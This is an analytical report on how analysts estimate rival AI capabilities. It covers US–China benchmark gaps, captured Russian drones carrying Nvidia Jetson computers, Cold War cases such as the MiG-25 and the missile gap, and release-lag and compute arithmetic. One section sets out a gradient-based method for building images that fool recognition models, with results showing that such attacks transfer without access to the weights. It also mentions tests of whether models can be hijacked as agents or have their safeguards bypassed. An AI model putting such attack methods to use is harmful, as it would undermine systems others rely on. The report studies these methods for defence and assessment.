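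Artificial Analysis's index can change quickly. In late October, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported that Moonshot AI's K3.1 Pro had scored 55, three points behind the best American model. A month later, K3.1 Pro's score had fallen by eight points and the gap had grown to 18. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in between, which probably explains the fall. But without old and new scores on the same version of the index, nobody can say how much of the wider gap reflects American progress.

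박 also reported that a DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash 1017, came second among all models on Artificial Analysis's cyber index, with a success rate of 57%. Irregular's long attack scenarios suggest that Chinese developers are well behind in cyber, although a reader of that index would think they were almost level.

### The question of CAISI's neutrality

The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda, which is reasonable given how Lutnick used the first DeepSeek study. CAISI answers to him, and it could bias an estimate without falsifying any score by choosing subjects in which American models are strong or by emphasising the comparison least favourable to the rival.

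Some of CAISI's conduct is evidence against deliberate bias. It chose its benchmark suite in advance and checked its V4 set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published GPQA Diamond score. It also reported results unfavourable to American companies. In May 2026 it found V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in the 2025 study, according to NIST's summary, one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

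Organisations with different interests also support the cyber estimates. A large gap suits an administration that wants to claim American leadership, while Anthropic benefits more from showing that GLM-5.3 is close behind. Anthropic still found GLM-5.3's exploit writing comparable to that of a model announced about four months earlier, which is consistent with NIST's estimate. UK AISI's estimate that GLM-5.2 is four months behind on short tasks also agrees with CAISI's result.

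The eight-month overall figure is harder to check. It is close to Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for Chinese models, but outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, one of the tests on which V4 did worst. CAISI said in May that it planned to publish a detailed description of PortBench and a fuller account of its method. If it also released each model's result on every public task, other researchers could change the weights, leave out the private tests and calculate how much of the eight-month lag remained.

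## Captured weapons and drones that carry AI

The AI in a military drone has no published benchmark scores, and an opponent cannot query it through an interface. The opponent can watch the drone in use, a limited form of black-box evaluation, or capture one and take it apart. Armed forces have long studied opponents' aircraft, radars and missiles in the same two ways, and some of those older cases show what outside observers got right and wrong.

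### The steps of an examination

Foreign materiel exploitation means acquiring another state's military equipment, dismantling it and testing it to learn what it can do. The equipment may come from a battlefield, a defector, an ally or a seller. In 1997 the United States bought 21 MiG-29 fighters from Moldova, partly to keep them away from Iran.

In American practice, a unit that finds enemy equipment reports it to the intelligence officer at its higher headquarters, who may order the unit to guard it in place or send it to the rear. Only trained personnel should examine mines and booby traps. A drone may carry an unexploded warhead, and a careless examiner could destroy the data in the drone's computer. It is sensible to shield the computer from radio signals, which might carry a command to erase it, and to copy its storage before switching it on.

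Specialists dismantle the captured item, photograph the parts and record makers' marks and serial numbers. In the laboratory they measure properties that outsiders could only estimate, such as the weight of an airframe or the power of a radar. If the equipment still works, crews test it against their own side's weapons. Commanders use the final report to learn how to defeat the equipment, planners use it to help decide what to buy, and engineers use it to build surrogates, which stand in for the enemy system in later tests.

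The United States dropped its programme after the Second World War and had little hard data on enemy weapons when the Korean War began. The work later became routine. The U.S. Army's regulation *Army Foreign Material Exploitation Program* (1987) replaced one from 1980. For fiscal year 2019, the Army requested about $13 million to acquire and examine foreign ground equipment, according to its *Exploitation of Foreign Items* (2018).

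### The MiG-25 and the MiG-21

The Soviet Union showed the MiG-25 at an air display near Moscow in 1967. Western analysts knew from Soviet record flights that it was extremely fast and could climb very high. In the early 1970s Israeli radar tracked one at about 3.2 times the speed of sound. Its very large wings suggested that it could also turn tightly. American officials feared a fighter that combined speed with agility, and this fear influenced the design of the F-15.

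The wings were misleading because photographs show an aircraft's size but not its weight. The hardest turn that a wing can support, as a multiple of gravity, is

n = qSC / W,

where q is the pressure of the oncoming air, S is the wing area, C is the most lift the wing's shape can give and W is the weight. If an aircraft weighs 1.5 times as much as analysts assume, n is only two-thirds of what they calculate.

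On 6 September 1976 the Soviet pilot Lieutenant Viktor Belenko defected by flying a MiG-25 to Hakodate in Japan. American and Japanese specialists dismantled it, and Japan returned it in crates that November. The airframe was mostly nickel steel, not the lighter titanium that many analysts had expected, so the aircraft needed its large wings just to carry its weight. It could pull at most about 4.5 times gravity, and about half that with full tanks. Its range was also short, with a combat radius of about 300 kilometres according to John Barron's *MiG Pilot* (1980), which draws on Belenko's account.

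The estimates of speed and altitude had been broadly right. By 1976 Western intelligence services had also correctly classed the MiG-25 mainly as an interceptor and reconnaissance aircraft. But Belenko explained that pilots were not supposed to exceed Mach 2.8, because going faster could ruin the engines. The Israeli radar reading was accurate, but squadrons could not routinely fly at the speed it recorded.

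Some parts were hard to interpret. The radar used vacuum tubes, which many observers took as a sign of backwardness. Others pointed out that tubes suited the radar's very high power, which made it difficult to jam, and that they tolerate heat and the electrical pulse from a nuclear explosion. The specialists could identify the tubes, but that didn't show why the designers had chosen them. Belenko also described an improved two-seat successor then in development, which the specialists could not have learned about by examining his aircraft.

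The Americans never flew Belenko's MiG-25, but an earlier project, HAVE DOUGHNUT, shows what test flights add to inspection on the ground. An Iraqi pilot had defected to Israel in a MiG-21 in 1966, and Israel lent the aircraft to the United States. In early 1968 American pilots made about 100 flights in it over Nevada, many of them in mock combat against American fighters. The MiG-21 could out-turn the F-4 Phantom at low speed, but its engine responded slowly to the throttle, its pilot had a poor view, and it shook badly when flying fast at low altitude. F-4 pilots could therefore do better by staying fast and avoiding slow turning fights. Engineers could have measured the engine's delay on a test stand, but the mock combat showed which weaknesses an opponent could exploit.

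### Nvidia computers in Russian drones

Ukrainian investigators who take apart Russian drones have found that several types carry a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that can run image-recognition models. By August 2026 they had linked it to four families of Russian weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The computer starts at $249 and, unlike AI chips for data centres, is not subject to American export controls. A weapon that carries one has enough computing power to recognise objects in video, but it may not choose its own targets, because the same computer could process video for a human operator or match the ground below to a map.

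The V2U is a small propeller-driven drone that dives into its target with a 2.9-kilogram warhead. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) lists the parts that Ukrainian military intelligence found, including a high-quality camera, a 128-gigabyte drive, a ground-facing laser sensor, and a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card. Reports differ on the model of the Chinese board that holds the Jetson. Long War Journal calls it a Leetop A603, while Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes the agency as calling it an A203.

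The agency stated without qualification that the V2U can search for and select targets autonomously, but it was more cautious about navigation. According to Interfax-Ukraine, the agency said the single GPS module "probably" meant Russia had given up on satellite navigation because of jamming, and that the drone "presumably" compared camera images with stored ones. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* instead mainly emphasizes the modem. The modem also lets a person fly the drone by video, so finding the Jetson does not prove that the V2U attacked without an operator.

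The evidence that V2Us cooperate is weaker still. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist who has inspected recovered V2Us, reported that seven of them formed a circle before attacking vehicles and people in the village of Velykyi Burluk. He thought they recognised one another by the coloured paint on their wings. The paint is physical evidence, but a programmed pattern or human operators could also explain the drones' behaviour. Long War Journal notes that Ukrainian military intelligence did not address swarming.

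| Weapon | Recovered | Inferred | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2U drone | Jetson, camera, storage drive, laser sensor, modem | Navigates by camera, selects targets and may work in groups | An operator can also control it through the modem |
| Geran-2 drone, version MS001 | Jetson, video encoder, jam-resistant antenna | Recognises targets and guides itself in the final stage | The video may also go to an operator |
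| S-71 Monochrome missile | Jetson | May use AI | The announcement describes no software |
| Molniya drone | Jetson, cameras, terrain images and code; no antennas for an operator | Chose its final target without an operator | The code is not public |

The MS001 is an upgraded Geran-2, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136. Litnarovych's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence listed 97 foreign components in one. The article says only that the Jetson "is believed to" enable target recognition, and that rerouting around air defences remains unconfirmed. A Ukrainian military official made a much stronger claim, calling the drone a "digital predator" that identifies targets on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. The parts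 list is compatible with his claim but doesn't establish it. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) says only that the Jetson in the missile "may indicate" AI.

The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is much stronger. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station there. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the drones in these attacks had cameras but no antennas to communicate with an operator. The one that killed the civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Its Jetson computer was unencrypted, so investigators could view the terrain images and read the code, which they said showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack. Operators had chosen the petrol station in advance, and the drone was apparently meant to pick a target there, such as a propane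 tank, but it hit an apartment building first.

The missing antennas, the radio silence and the code all support the same conclusion, but the public depends on Ukrainian officials and experts for most of this evidence. The reporters photographed Jetsons in two other recovered drones and Nvidia confirmed what they were, which independently confirms the hardware but not the software. Ukraine also has an interest in how others interpret such finds, and the announcement about the S-71 missile ends with a call for stronger sanctions pressure.

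Russia examines Ukrainian drones in the same way. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, cites Russian technical intelligence reports on captured Bumblebees, Ukrainian drones that use AI to guide the last part of an attack. The reports described the drones' components as of "the highest quality" and warned that the technology would be effective.

### What a captured drone cannot show

The Zaporizhzhia investigators could read the software only because it was unencrypted. If Russia encrypts the next version, or the impact destroys the storage, investigators may recover the same chip but learn nothing about the model. Data held only in working memory normally disappears when the power fails.

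A readable module still doesn't contain the developer's training pictures. The code may name propane tanks as a target, but examiners can't look up whether the training pictures included tanks in snow or similar-looking water tanks. If the module works, they can play recorded video into it and see what it selects.

This kind of test requires many pictures. Ten kinds of object, eight viewing directions, four seasons, five types of weather and four times of day make 6,400 combinations. At 100 pictures each, that is 640,000 pictures. A module that processed ten a second would finish in about 18 hours, but collecting the pictures could take months. The test would still miss any conditions that nobody thought to include.

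Numbers fielded are another gap. Beskrestnov estimated in May 2025 that Russia was using 30 to 50 V2Us a day, but one captured V2U can neither confirm nor refute this. Several specimens can help if their serial numbers run in order. If examiners have k specimens and the highest serial number is m, a standard estimate of the total built is

N = m + m/k − 1.

Five captured drones whose highest serial number is 80 would suggest that about 95 were built. The Allies used similar methods on German tanks in the Second World War. Ruggles and Brodie's *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (1947) reports a serial-number estimate of 327 tanks for August 1942, compared with 342 in German records and 1,550 in the conventional intelligence estimate. Serial numbers on Jetson modules would not support the same kind of estimate, because Nvidia sells the modules to many other customers.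 A model file has no serial number, and copying it costs almost nothing.

Where a weapon falls is also informative, but only as a basis for inference. Ukrainian military intelligence identified a drone shot down over Kyiv on 16 March as a Lancet, and Kyiv Post wrote that this suggested Russia may have modified the type. Ruzic gives a range of 45 kilometres for a recent export version, too short to reach Kyiv from Russian-held territory. UNN's *The GUR confirmed "Lancet" debris during a Russian attack* reports that the agency also published a list of 62 foreign components in Lancet and Scalpel drones. The list doesn't explain how a Lancet reached Kyiv. It may have had a larger battery, been released from a carrier aircraft or been launched from nearby.

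### Predicting a recognition model's errors

An examiner who has an image-recognition model's weights can use gradients to design pictures that fool it. One simple method changes every pixel by the same small amount, ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x).

Here x is the picture and L measures the model's error, so the sign gives the choice between brightening and darkening each pixel.

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much this knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a small model to sort pictures into ten categories and attacked it with the method above. An attacker without the weights trained a substitute model and used it to design the altered pictures. The target model classified 73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

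| What the attacker knew | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|
| The weights and the model's design | 8% |
| The training data and the design, but not the weights | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

The attacker who knew nothing about the model's insides reduced its accuracy by 55 percentage points, 85% of the 65-point reduction possible with full knowledge. When the researchers blurred the substitute's training pictures to make them less like the originals, the model's accuracy on pictures altered for the attack rose from 18% to 20%. Attacks often transfer because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes.

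This experiment probably overstates what an attacker could do to a drone. It used a small, old-fashioned model, and Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary from case to case. The attacker also changed the image's pixels directly, which on a drone would require getting into its computer. On a battlefield, the attacker has to paint or cover the object, and the pattern must work from several angles and distances. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such attacks pose less risk to American forces than academic research implies, and that simpler measures are often cheaper and more effective.

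Tom's Hardware reports that Zaporizhzhia's defenders put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting and propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. They only needed to know that the drones looked for tanks to do this. The captured code showed that, and the choice of targets might eventually have suggested it. With a working module, they could also test the sheeting by playing the module video of covered and uncovered tanks. Otherwise, they would learn mainly from further attacks, in which a drone might miss for another reason.

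### The Pentagon's work in 2025

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of American weapons under realistic conditions. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity* describes a unit that the office runs with the Defense Intelligence Agency. In fiscal year 2025 the unit evaluated the use of AI in adversary systems and the acquisition and exploitation of foreign equipment. It also produced 19 reports and researched 38 projects in AI-enabled electronic warfare, which involves jamming, deceiving and protecting radars and radios.

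Nothing in the account shows that the 38 projects involved captured systems, and it includes no findings on how well any adversary's AI performs. The reports covered topics such as building models of AI-driven threats, designing tests and handling software that learns while in use. Such software is especially hard to examine because it may react differently to the hundredth test than to the first, whereas an ordinary jammer chooses from fixed responses that a laboratory can list. Two laboratories would have to restore the software to the same starting state before each trial to get comparable results.

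Surrogates make the problem harder. The unit oversees checks of how far each surrogate differs from the real threat, and it supported 14 of them during the year. A surrogate for a conventional radar can match the original's power and frequencies, but one for an AI-driven radar would also have to make similar decisions in untested situations, which is difficult to verify even with the original in the laboratory.

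### How long a specimen stays representative

Belenko's aircraft was good evidence about several hundred others because the Soviet Union could not rebuild them quickly. It responded with a new version that had a different radar and improved engines, but production began in 1978 and refits of older aircraft came after that. The West's findings therefore stayed accurate for most of the fleet for at least two years.

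Drones change faster. Photographs in Long War Journal show that the V2U's design changed over time, and Ruzic writes that the Lancet's engineers respond to problems within weeks. Software can change faster still. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an army needs days to weeks to develop a fix for an attack on its AI, but only hours to install it. The army has to notice the attack first, which may take much longer.

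A developer can train several models on separate parts of its data, use one, and keep the others in reserve in case an enemy captures the first. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker with full knowledge of the captured model would know much less about its replacement, but each model is weaker because it has less training data. Switching may also help little, since accuracy on altered pictures would rise only from 8% to 18% if the attacker then knew no more than the black-box attacker in their experiment.

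The hardware limits what an update can do. Nvidia makes Jetson Orin modules with between 4 and 64 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per weight, an 8-gigabyte module can hold a model of at most 8 billion weights, and fewer in practice because other software needs space. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would need about 195 such modules. An examiner who identifies the exact Jetson in a drone can therefore estimate the largest model that any future update could run.

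Every unmodified copy of K3's published weights is identical, so a downloaded language model represents its version better than a captured aircraft represents a fleet. But it may stop reflecting the rival's current ability sooner. Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro within a few months of K3, and a developer that keeps its weights private can change the model for every customer overnight. Engineers could estimate the MiG-25's top speed from its engines and airframe, but nobody can yet calculate the limits of a language model's abilities from its weights.

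## Estimating what the rival has not released

An assessor can test only models they can download or reach through an interface. The rival may also have a stronger unreleased model, a version adapted for its armed forces, or enough computing power to run a familiar model at a much larger scale. Captured equipment provides some information about a few military systems, but analysts depend on indirect evidence for the rest. They can start with the published lag between the two sides' released models and consider how long each side waits before releasing a model.

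### From the public lag to the internal lag

Suppose the leader first has a certain capability at time t_L and releases it after a delay d_L. The rival first has the same capability at time t_R and releases it after a delay d_R. The public lag P is the difference between the release dates:

P = (t_R + d_R) − (t_L + d_L).

The internal lag G is t_R − t_L, the difference between the dates on which the two sides first had the capability. Rearranging gives

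G = P + d_L − d_R.

A leader that holds its models back is further ahead than its releases suggest, and a rival that does so is less far behind.

CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro's public lag at about 8 months. If American developers wait 2 to 5 months before releasing a model and Chinese developers wait up to 6 months, the internal lag is between 4 and 13 months.

| | Rival releases at once | Rival waits 6 months |
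|---|---|---|
| Leader waits 2 months | 10 months | 4 months |
| Leader waits 5 months | 13 months | 7 months |

These delays are assumptions. If every value within each range is equally likely and the two delays are independent, the internal lag has a 50% chance of being between 7 and 10 months.

The best-known public evidence on the leader's delay in releasing models is Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but considered it too dangerous for general release. Ordinary customers got a model of this kind in June, with Fable 5, so they waited about two months plus however long Anthropic had Mythos Preview before announcing it.

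An analyst has to use the same definition of release throughout. Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, which performed similarly at writing exploits, were announced about four months apart. Those four months start in April and already include the two months of restricted access, so adding the two months would count them twice. The analyst must also use the delay for the model being compared. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, so the relevant delay in the 8-month example is OpenAI's with GPT-5 in 2025, and Anthropic's caution over Mythos Preview is little help.

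According to Interconnects, the Chinese developer Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it. The company held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks. If DeepSeek was equally quick with V4, the internal lag in the example is 10 to 13 months. Other developers may take longer. Chinese developers must register public AI products and pass a government security assessment before deploying them, according to *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. An export licence under the October draft rules could add further delay.

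If DeepSeek had kept a model of V4's ability for a year before releasing it, the internal lag would be between −2 and 1 months, and the two countries would be about level. The formula assumes that both sides eventually release what they have, but a model built for the armed forces may never be released and so would have no release date to use.

### Chips and training compute

Training a leading model takes thousands of processors working for weeks or months, and these are harder to hide than a file of weights. The number of operations in a training run is

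C = n × r × u × t,

where n is the number of processors, r is the most operations each can do per second, u is the share of that speed they reach in practice and t is the time in seconds. Take 32,000 processors, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and working at 40% of full speed. In 90 days they would do about 10^26 operations, the threshold in China's draft export rules and roughly five times Epoch AI's estimate for the largest Chinese runs. With 10,000 of the same processors, the run would take about 290 days.

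A reliable chip count gives a rough ceiling on what a rival could have trained by a certain date. The rival may not have trained anything that large, because it may have used the chips to serve customers or divided them among many small experiments. A count can also miss chips that the rival rents abroad or has smuggled in.

Analysts can also estimate training compute from a model's size and the number of tokens it was trained on. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token, so a model with 100 billion active weights and 20 trillion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Developers sometimes publish both numbers for a released model, but outsiders rarely have either for an unreleased one.

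This rule covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of general text. Later stages now use much more of the computing. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, cites estimates by SemiAnalysis in a December 2026 ChinaTalk essay. Pre-training's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026, while the share of later training rose from about 5% to 55%. An estimate of pre-training would also miss the whole improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai attributes to later training.

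Chips also limit how many copies of a model a rival can run. Kimi K3 fits on a server with eight B300 processors, so 100,000 processors could run 12,500 copies at once. A country with a tenth as many processors could have an equally good model but attack or analyse far fewer targets at a time. Qian regards the supply of advanced chips and memory as China's main constraint. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but extra electricity can't make up for a shortage of processors.

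### Papers, patents and procurement notices

Chinese military researchers publish some of their work. OODA Loop's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* summarises a 2026 Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents, including material collected by the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. Reuters found that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and other military institutions had widely distilled OpenAI's and Anthropic's models into smaller, specialised ones that could run locally with much less computing power.

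These papers and patents are good evidence of what the researchers were trying to do and how, but weaker evidence of what the PLA can do. A paper may describe a prototype that never left the laboratory, and a patent may cover something that no unit uses. Researchers on the most secret projects probably don't publish. The use of outputs from American models may also suggest that these researchers had no access to a much stronger secret Chinese model, since they would then have had less need for those outputs. This inference is tentative, because a secret model might be open to only a few units.

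Procurement notices can show what a military buyer wants, when it wants it and sometimes who won the contract. They seldom show whether the product worked. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a partial Chinese translation of Remler's report, includes a passage from his chapter on military uses that draws on such data from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group. The group found growing use of Chinese models, especially Alibaba's and DeepSeek's, for tasks such as intelligence analysis. In its data, 70% of the organisations that won AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024 were non-traditional suppliers. An analyst who watched only the established arms companies would miss most of the winners.

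Remler also uses public benchmarks to estimate what a military version might do. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which a model solves software problems by typing commands, Kimi K2.5 scored 50.8% and GLM-5 56.2%, against 54% for GPT-5.2 and 65% for Claude Opus 4.6. He considers this performance good enough for selective use in intelligence analysis and planning. Using large models in weapons is harder, because they need too much power to run on board, and a network connection adds too much delay for fast combat.

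For comparison, the American armed forces reportedly used Claude to help identify targets in Iran in 2026, when they struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. An analyst could not have predicted that number from Claude's benchmark scores alone, because it also depended on the intelligence, software and weapons around the model. Remler accepts that analysts can probably make a full assessment of the PLA's operational use of AI only in classified settings.

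### Human sources, intercepts and the weighing of evidence

An employee of a Chinese developer may know about a model that nobody outside the company has seen, and an intercepted message may reveal its release date. The law restricts how agencies obtain such evidence, and the source may be mistaken, boastful or under the rival's control. Even an honest insider may only repeat the developer's own test results, which are open to the same doubts as published ones. A more useful source would supply the model's answers to questions the analysts already use to test other models.

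An analyst can combine reports by multiplying odds. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival is holding back a much stronger model, or odds of 1 to 9. An insider then reports that such a model exists. If this report is three times as likely when the model exists as when it doesn't, the odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. A second, equally strong report would raise the probability to 50%, but only if it came from an independent source. If both reports came from the same engineer, the probability should stay at 25%.

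American intelligence agencies have a common vocabulary for such judgements. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) gives two interchangeable sets of terms in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203).

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
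| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

In the insider example, the first report raises the judgement from "very unlikely" to "unlikely". Counting the same engineer twice would wrongly raise it further, to a "roughly even chance".

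ICD 203 separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgement. That confidence depends on the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They must also distinguish information from assumptions, state any assumption the argument depends on, and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

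In the 8-month example, if every delay in the assumed ranges is equally likely, there is a 75% chance that America's internal lead exceeds seven months. An analyst could call such a lead "likely" and say in a separate sentence that confidence is low because nobody has measured the delays. The analyst would also state the main assumption, that the rival releases its best models within six months, and say that the two countries could be level if the true delay were a year. The wording also depends on the threshold, since on the same assumptions a lead of more than six months has an 89% chance and would be "very likely".

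Researchers at the National Intelligence University wrote in 2019 that ICD 203 had never defined confidence levels, so agencies used different criteria for them. All of the agencies emphasised the quality of sources, but only some also considered the number of assumptions or the chance of deception. Many analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The researchers also called it nonsensical to describe an event as almost certain while having low confidence in that judgement. If they are right, an analyst who has little evidence about a rival's release delays should avoid extreme terms such as "almost certain".

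The directive binds intelligence agencies, and CAISI is not one. CAISI's published estimates give margins of error for test scores, but those margins don't account for what a developer has not released.

### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

American analysts had a similar problem after August 1957, when the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Within weeks, it also launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States could monitor test flights but could not count the missiles in the field. That December, American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

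The agencies lowered their forecasts over the next two years, but not by nearly enough. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, compares the estimate approved in February 1960 with the numbers analysts established later.

| Date | Actual number of launchers | Agencies' estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
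| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies based the low figures in these forecasts on the assumed output of one missile factory and the high figures on the assumed output of two. CIA analysts had also accepted the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's February 1959 claim that mass production had begun. The missile flew well, so they expected the Soviet Union to deploy it widely. But it was cumbersome, and its fuel did not keep for long once loaded. Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better design.

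Some evidence already pointed to a small missile force. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 more test flights by July 1959, but by August the Soviet Union had made only 15. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles could require up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of such an effort. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam. The estimators held that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was none.

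That principle is reasonable for a single hidden site but much less so for a large force. If reconnaissance covers a fraction c of the places where sites might be, the chance of missing all of m randomly placed sites is (1 − c)^m. At eight launchers per site, 140 launchers would need 18 sites. At 20% coverage, the chance of missing all 18 is 0.8^18, or about 2%. This is only an illustration, because the real sites were not placed at random. But it shows why the failure to find any should have counted for more.

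Direct observation corrected the estimate. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane sent to photograph two suspected sites, Plesetsk and Yur'ya. Three months later, the Corona satellite programme produced its first usable pictures of the country, and by June 1961 better pictures showed the deployment of a second type of missile. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, also reported in 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a large force that hardly existed. Parkinson and Potter consider his word insufficient by itself, but it fitted the other evidence.

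In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 long-range launchers. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) says they had good coverage of more than half of the most likely deployment areas. Two weeks earlier, according to a memorandum in State Department records, estimates within the government had ranged from "a few" to 125. The new figure was still too high, but the forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 included the actual number, 91. The Air Force dissented and predicted about 250. The same evidence supported the earlier estimate of 250 to 300 medium-range launchers, so the analysts had not exaggerated every part of the Soviet force.

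Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible for the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that analysts had fairly good evidence about the missile's performance but only fragmentary evidence about its production and deployment. Similarly, testers can measure GLM-5.3 in detail and still know little about what Z.ai or the PLA has trained since. An analyst who assumed that China had trained the largest model its chips allow would repeat the mistake of estimating the number of missiles from the number of factories.

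Satellites are less useful for assessing AI because they can photograph a data centre but can't show what its processors are training. A finished model also needs no launch site. Failing to find a secret model is therefore weaker evidence that none exists than failing to find 18 missile sites, and analysts could underestimate a rival's AI as easily as they overestimated Soviet missiles.

### How officials use the estimates

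On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. In the foreword, the chairmen wrote that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas such as cybersecurity. Their claim is consistent with NIST's estimate that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind in cybersecurity, but not with the longer lags that CAISI has found for Chinese models' overall ability. The chairmen compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview but not with the newer Mythos 5.

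Most of the report is about dependence on Chinese models. Over seven months, the committees collected evidence from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The true share could be higher, because OpenRouter has no record of models that companies run on their own machines.

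Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists some of the 12 recommendations. The government would ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and bar spending federal cybersecurity grants on them. The committees also want to build an American alternative, track where Chinese models are running, and penalise illicit extraction from American ones. Most of these proposals don't depend on whether the lag is four months or eight.

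Uren supports the idea of an American alternative but finds the report vague about specific risks. He thinks its warning that ordinary evaluations may miss security problems applies to any AI system, and notes that DoorDash already treats a model's outputs as untrusted and checks model files with cryptographic hashes. The committees do offer one concrete case, the breach of several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The model only had to be good enough for the job, even if it was well behind the American frontier.

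Remler argues more generally that governments should assess what Chinese systems can do in absolute terms, because a wide American lead can make officials complacent and a narrow one can make them defeatist. If a Chinese model became able to carry out a whole cyber attack by itself, the danger would increase even if American models had improved faster.

Remler mainly proposes that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. Classified or confidential parts would reach American officials, and allies where appropriate, within 96 hours. The rule would cover new model families and significant upgrades from at least seven developers. Each assessment would test whether attackers can hijack the model when it acts as an agent, whether users can get past its safeguards, and how it censors answers. Remler suggests a budget of $10 million to $20 million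 a year for CAISI's work on China. He also wants a classified testing programme at the Energy Department's laboratories for questions such as how Chinese models perform at military planning.

CAISI has so far taken longer. Its GLM-5.2 assessment came out 31 days after the model's release, and its GLM-5.3 assessment 34 days after that model's announcement. CAISI and UK AISI published their K3 results in seven days, but ran only some of their tests. Three days might be enough for Remler's minimum list, but not for a serious attempt at retraining, and the weights may not be available by then. Remler accepts that the first assessment might be preliminary. He reports that the Commerce Department published its first three assessments weeks or months after the technical work was complete, so a deadline could bring publication forward even if testing took just as long.

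The Chinese magazine *Wenhua Zongheng* translated parts of the report, and Huxiu republished the translation in September 2026. In its introduction, the magazine calls the report a product of confrontational thinking and says Americans use such security threats to lobby for the suppression of China. It warns readers not to take Remler's claims as objective fact.

Qian doubts that measured gaps drive American policy at all. Evaluations have consistently found Chinese models behind, yet many people in Washington still describe China as catching up or about to win. When Qian asked people there how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian blames fear of losing a race, which leads people to mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities and single examples for general patterns. For example, a few prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100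 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

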